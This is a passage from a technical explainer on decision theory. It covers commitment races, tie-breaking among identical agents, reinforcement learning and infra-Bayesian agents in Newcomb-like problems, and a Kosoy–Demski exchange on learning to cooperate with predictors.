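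Going straight only if the other driver has not committed to doing so avoids the crash, but it gives a driver who foresees this policy a strong reason to commit. An agent loses the race if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came first in time. It therefore has a motive to commit before thinking very much.

Even well-meant commitments can conflict. Two agents might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, to discourage bullies. If they have slightly different ideas of what is fair, each will punish the other for a reasonable request.

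One suggested defense against unfair demands is to refuse them often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two agents can divide $10 if they agree, and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns less than $5 on average, so committing to it early gains nothing. Agents that disagree only slightly about fairness will still usually reach a deal. A demand of $5.50, for instance, would fail about one time in 11. But this defense works only once the agents have a rough idea of what is fair, and nobody has shown how to derive the rule from a general decision theory.

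Another suggestion is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which agents can withdraw theirs after seeing what others have done. This could start a new race over the withdrawals. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent could avoid being influenced by committing before it simulates the other agent. The author later found a possibly fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating.

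### Identical agents with different numbers

Choosing among equilibria can be a problem even for agents with the same code and the same prior. In the volunteer's dilemma from loops, one of 1,000 identical agents has to pay $1 so that the others can get $1,000,000 each. Deterministic agents without serial numbers would all make the same choice. Since each would lose $1 if everyone volunteered, none of them volunteers.

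Serial numbers let the agents act differently, but they also create 1,000 equally good policies, one for each possible volunteer. Identical agents will all choose the same policy, as long as their tie-breaking rule does not depend on their own numbers. Agents that follow the same decision theory but break ties differently could end up with no volunteer. If each agent picked the designated number independently and at random, there would be a 37 percent chance of this happening, because no agent would have picked its own number.

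The tie-breaking rule also disadvantages the agent it selects. An agent that already knows it will be the volunteer would not want to adopt FDT, just as a CDT agent would not want to adopt it after losing the coin toss in counterfactual mugging.

A commenter asked whether a good decision theory should have to pick a particular number when it could choose at random. In this game, choosing at random does almost as well as a shared tie-breaking rule. If each agent volunteers with a probability of about 0.7 percent, its average payoff is about $992,000, compared with $999,000 under the shared rule. The agents don't have to agree on a number, and small differences in their probabilities of volunteering would hardly change the result.

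## Can an agent learn that it faces a predictor?

The volunteers know the rules of their game, and almost every agent in the earlier examples knows that there is a predictor, what it rewards and how often its forecasts are right. Outside a thought experiment, an agent would have to learn these things from experience, and some of the most common learning methods would teach it to take both boxes.

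### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favors those that have earned the most reward. The standard theory describes the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A predictor doesn't fit this description, because it responds to how the agent chooses and not just to what the agent does.

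*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which rewards and transitions can depend directly on the agent's policy, including the probability it gives each action, as well as on its actions. One example is a self-driving car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, and the drop in accidents seems well worth the slightly longer trips. But once everyone knows that cars of this type are always cautious, other drivers cut them off and the trips take much longer. The trial missed this because it measured the effect of driving cautiously on a given day rather than the effect of a policy of always driving cautiously.

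Their version of Newcomb's problem has 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The average rewards are

- one-boxing: 10*p*
- two-boxing: 10*p* + 5

Under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

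Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate what each action earns, usually take the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. Suppose such an agent takes one box 99 percent of the time and both boxes the other 1 percent. The opaque box is nearly always full, so one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing earns 14.9. The agent learns this and takes both boxes more often. Once it does so in 99 percent of rounds, the box is nearly always empty, and the averages are 0.1 and 5.1. Two-boxing still has the higher average, so the agent keeps doing it and earns about 5 per round instead of nearly 10, even though its estimates can be correct throughout.

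### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from the philosophical view that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best once the agent has decided. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which also has the lowest average reward of any policy.

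Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. Otherwise, the agent would eventually estimate that another action had a higher reward and move away from the policy. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate for every action, which normally requires the agent to keep experimenting forever. An agent that stops experimenting can settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing, because it never learns what reward the alternative would bring.

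A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in one of them. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding him. If the agent usually chooses Damascus, Aleppo is safer, and vice versa. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy here.

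ε-greedy learners, a common type, nearly always take the action that currently looks best. They can't divide their choices evenly, so they can't settle on any policy in this problem. Softmax learners raise an action's probability smoothly as its estimated value rises. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which the best policy is to flee to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax learners never settle.

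### What the predictor forecasts

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, had reached the opposite conclusion about Newcomb's problem two years earlier. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy wrote that any reinforcement learner that plays repeatedly will learn to take one box, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The agent will believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, whatever the physical order of events.

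The two conclusions are about different predictors. As Bell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, in most versions of the problem the predictor forecasts the agent's actual *choice* with a fixed accuracy, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose the forecast is right 90 percent of the time, even when the agent is experimenting. If one box always holds 5 and the other holds 10 only when the predictor forecasts one-boxing, then one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so the agent learns to take one box.

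If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, an experiment doesn't change the forecast. An agent that experiments at random is in effect running a controlled trial on its own actions, which removes any correlation that isn't causal. It ends up behaving like a CDT agent although nobody programmed it to. Bell and colleagues consider this setup more realistic for AI systems, because a program's choices can be practically random even though anyone with its code can read off the probabilities.

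One remedy is for the agent to test whole policies, following each for many rounds and recording the rewards. Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind of learning usually found that the agent settles on the policy with the highest expected utility according to EDT, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. But this method is slow because there are so many policies to try.

### Incomplete hypotheses

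An agent could learn faster by forming hypotheses about how its world works. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates on what it sees, but the usual guarantees that this works assume that one of the hypotheses is true. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained why that assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to model. The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent. A full description of a predictor that simulates the agent would have to include the agent, so it would be too complex to be one of those hypotheses.

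Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with a co-author who writes as Diffractor, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the partial description. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says the agent maximizes its lowest expected value over the set, as if an adversary were choosing the distribution. The theory's developers call this adversary Murphy.

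*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior over the possible values, and different priors favor different machines. An infra-Bayesian agent plays the second machine because its worst case is 0.4 instead of 0.3. It keeps doing so even if the first machine has been paying better, since an adversary could have arranged that to tempt it.

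Incomplete hypotheses also help with evidential blackmail, in which an honest researcher's message makes paying seem like evidence that there is no scandal. Kosoy made the argument for a version about termites, but it also works with the figures used earlier. Under one hypothesis, the chance of a scandal is 0.4 percent whatever the agent does, so refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of no more than $0.6 million. Under another, there is never a scandal when the agent pays. If the researcher predicts perfectly, this second hypothesis also fits everything the agent will ever observe. But the agent can pay only if the message comes, and the second hypothesis doesn't specify whether it will, so in the worst case the agent still loses $150 million. The agent learns to refuse because the first hypothesis gives the better guarantee.

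### An update that keeps the other branches

An infra-Bayesian agent also updates differently. Each member of its set combines a probability distribution *μ* with a weight *λ* and an extra number *b*, called the offset. If *f* is the return from each possible history, the member's value is

*λ* · E*μ*[*f*] + *b*.

When an observation rules out some branches of the future, a Bayesian agent discards them and rescales the probabilities of the rest. An infra-Bayesian agent removes them from *μ* but adds the value it expected from them to the offset *b*. If the set has only one member, this adds the same amount to every option's value, so the agent chooses as a Bayesian would. The offset can change the decision only if the set has several members with different offsets.

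*Belief functions and decision theory*, part of the 2020 series of posts that introduced the theory, represents a predictor by a set of environments, each with a different forecast built in. For counterfactual mugging there are two, one in which Omega expects the agent to pay and one in which Omega expects it to refuse. If the agent ever acts against the built-in forecast, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward. Murphy tries to minimize the reward, so it always picks a forecast that matches what the agent will do.

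The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for $100. The agent has ruled out tails, but the offset still includes the value of tails, which is $5,000 if Omega expected payment and nothing if it expected refusal. The $100 counts as $50, because the agent has not rescaled the probability of heads from one half to 1.

| | Omega expected payment | Omega expected refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,000 − $50 | Nirvana | $4,950 |
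| Refuse | Nirvana | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays because it finds the same $4,950 advantage in paying that UDT finds without updating. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that an infra-Bayesian agent's judgment after an update always agrees with its judgment beforehand. If the agent is certain how its environment depends on its policy, it chooses as a UDT agent would. To calculate the offset, however, it has to know what it would have done in the branches it didn't see, and according to the post, real agents do not fully know this.

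One objection is that the agent cooperates only because somebody added an infinite reward to force the forecast to match the policy. The more recent *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does not use Nirvana. It treats a mismatch as a contradiction and deletes that branch's probability, which gives Murphy a similar reason to avoid mismatches. This is tidier but only partly answers the objection, since the link between policy and forecast is still built into the hypothesis. The theory's advantage is that an agent with many hypotheses can learn to rely on this one if it offers the best guarantee.

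### Pseudocausality

The method works only if Murphy risks something by choosing a false forecast, and there is no such risk in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 if it sees the million and to take both boxes otherwise. Murphy can choose the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes whatever it sees. The second box is then empty and the agent takes both, as the forecast implies. It never sees the full box, so it can't prove the forecast wrong. In the worst case this policy earns $1,000, the same as always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

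*Pseudocausality* rules out such cases. If policy A is the best one, the problem is pseudocausal when A does no better than any policy B that differs from it only in situations that never arise under B. Less formally, a false forecast must always have some chance of being exposed. The original Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and evidential blackmail meet this condition.

*Belief functions and decision theory* points out that perfect predictors cause trouble only when the agent has to make a *good* situation slightly worse in order to reach it at all, as when it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Refusing blackmail makes a *bad* situation worse so that it won't arise. This causes no trouble, because if Murphy chooses the false forecast that the agent will pay, the agent receives the threat and can prove the forecast wrong by refusing. Transparent Newcomb causes no trouble for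 the same reason if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box.

A small error rate makes the standard transparent problem pseudocausal too. Suppose the predictor fills the second box with probability *e* even for agents that would take both. If Murphy picks the false forecast, the agent will sometimes see a full box and contradict the forecast by leaving the $1,000. When a contradiction leads to infinite reward, any *e* above zero deters Murphy. In the more recent version, a contradiction only removes a probability of *e* in each round. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that leaving the $1,000 and taking it are tied in this version if the game is played once. Over *n* rounds, the case where the agent finds the box empty every time keeps a weight of only (1 − *e*)^*n*, so leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy with enough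 rounds. At an error rate of 1 percent, that weight is 37 percent after 100 rounds and less than 0.01 percent after 1,000.

So a more accurate predictor can be harder to learn about, even though greater accuracy always strengthened the case for cooperating in the earlier calculations. If the error rate drops from one in a hundred to one in a million, the false story's weight takes about a million rounds instead of 100 to fall to the same 37 percent. If the predictor makes no errors, the weight never falls.

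In the 2021 interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, but the transparent problem with a perfect predictor is an exception. This exception is arguably acceptable. A learning agent has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, whereas UDT requires it to keep to a policy even in situations that its own beliefs exclude. Experience also could never show that a predictor's error rate is exactly zero.

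A more serious limitation is that the agent needs the right hypothesis to begin with. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its own treatment of these problems "cheating, in a sense" for this reason. It calls a family of hypotheses *learnable* if, when the agent cares enough about the distant future, some policy does almost as well under each hypothesis as an agent that knew from the start which one held. The post proves that the best policy for a prior over a learnable family will learn that family. It leaves open whether an agent could learn about predictors starting from a suitably broad prior.

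### A first implementation

The slot-machine example comes from a May 2026 paper that describes the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner for simple problems of this sort. Its authors also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's probability *p* of taking one box and forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*), where *q* is its accuracy. The agent's average reward is therefore

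10 · [*p*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*)] + (1 − *p*).

The expected payoff rises with *p* when the predictor's accuracy *q* is above 0.55, the threshold given earlier for these payoffs. In simulations with accuracies from 0.5 to 1, the agent calculated the value of many policies and picked the best. It took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it. A value-based learner would drift toward taking both boxes at every accuracy, because this predictor also responds to the agent's probabilities.

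However, the agent didn't learn any of this. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Since the agent had no doubts about the predictor, worst-case reasoning didn't affect its choice either. The test confirms that an agent that compares policies will cooperate once someone has told it these facts.

With the same payoffs, suppose the agent knows only that *q* is between 0.5 and 1 and wants the highest worst-case average payoff. One-boxing earns at least 5 on average, with the minimum at *q* = 0.5, while two-boxing earns only 1 if the predictor is perfect. An agent that has to choose between these two policies should take one box. But if it can randomize, it does better by tossing a fair coin, because the opaque box is then full half the time and the agent averages 5.5, whatever the predictor's accuracy.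 Always taking one box offers the best guarantee only if the agent can establish that *q* is at least 0.55.

This caution can lower the infra-Bayesian agent's score. In another of the paper's experiments, which had no predictor, the agent chose between two options, and in some worlds the one with the higher reward carried a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When only 1 percent of worlds had this trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell short of the best policy by 40 points, and the Bayesian agent by 0.4. When 99 percent of worlds had the trap but the Bayesian agent assumed that only 1 percent did, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell short by about 10 points, and the Bayesian agent by about 610.

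### Learning to cooperate with a weaker predictor

In the comments on Finnveden's post, Abram Demski asked Kosoy what a learner would do in a repeated version of the "agent simulates predictor" problem, where the predictor is much slower than the agent. Demski worried that it might settle on taking both boxes or never settle at all. Whether it was taking one box or both, the hypothesis that it could earn more by switching would look attractive.

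Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. A slow predictor that learns from the agent's past choices is simple enough to be one of the agent's hypotheses. The agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and will keep one-boxing. If the predictor analyzes only the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will learn to take both boxes. Kosoy doubted that the second case was a fair test, because one could write a "predictor" that always defects and add a code comment that it does so only because it knows the agent will defect.

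Demski replied that even the first kind of predictor might not be enough if the agent met it rarely and cared little about the future. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the agent values a dollar at the next meeting as much as *δ* dollars today. Cooperating loses the agent *K* now and gains it *B* next time, so it is worthwhile if *δ* is greater than *K*/*B*. The gap in the predictor's accuracy has to exceed the same ratio. With Newcomb's usual amounts, the agent takes both boxes only if it values a dollar at the next meeting at less than a tenth of a cent today. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, it defects if it values the future less than half as much as the present.

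Kosoy thought an agent that impatient *should* take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. Demski thought the problem was something other than impatience. If the slow predictor could also learn from the agent's code, it might be right the first time, and an agent disposed to take one box would then be richer in that round too. The same problem affects a patient agent that knows it is meeting its last predictor. It takes both boxes because it has no future rewards to protect, and even a weak predictor can foresee this. If the agent knows in advance which meeting will be the last, it may also lose its reason to cooperate in the one before, and then in each earlier one.

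Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting a series of predictors, and would then also learn that taking one box leads them to cooperate. Demski suggested that the agent could get this experience by thinking. Before it decides, it could practice on smaller problems of the same kind and notice that it often does better by deciding early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

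Kosoy thought this sounded fairly reasonable and described a learner that might do it. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate the agent, which works unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and avoids such programs. This hypothesis guarantees the agent the payoff for mutual cooperation. The agent could also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its own state, but that hypothesis doesn't specify what the state will be, so it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection. As long as the agent can't get more than the cooperative payoff by exploiting the predictor, it comes to rely on the first hypothesis and cooperates.

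Demski's policy selection needs a designer to fix in advance how early the agent commits. Kosoy's learner learns from experience when to stop thinking, but it needs many rounds. An agent that meets a single predictor, with nothing similar in its past, still has to rely on the beliefs it started with.
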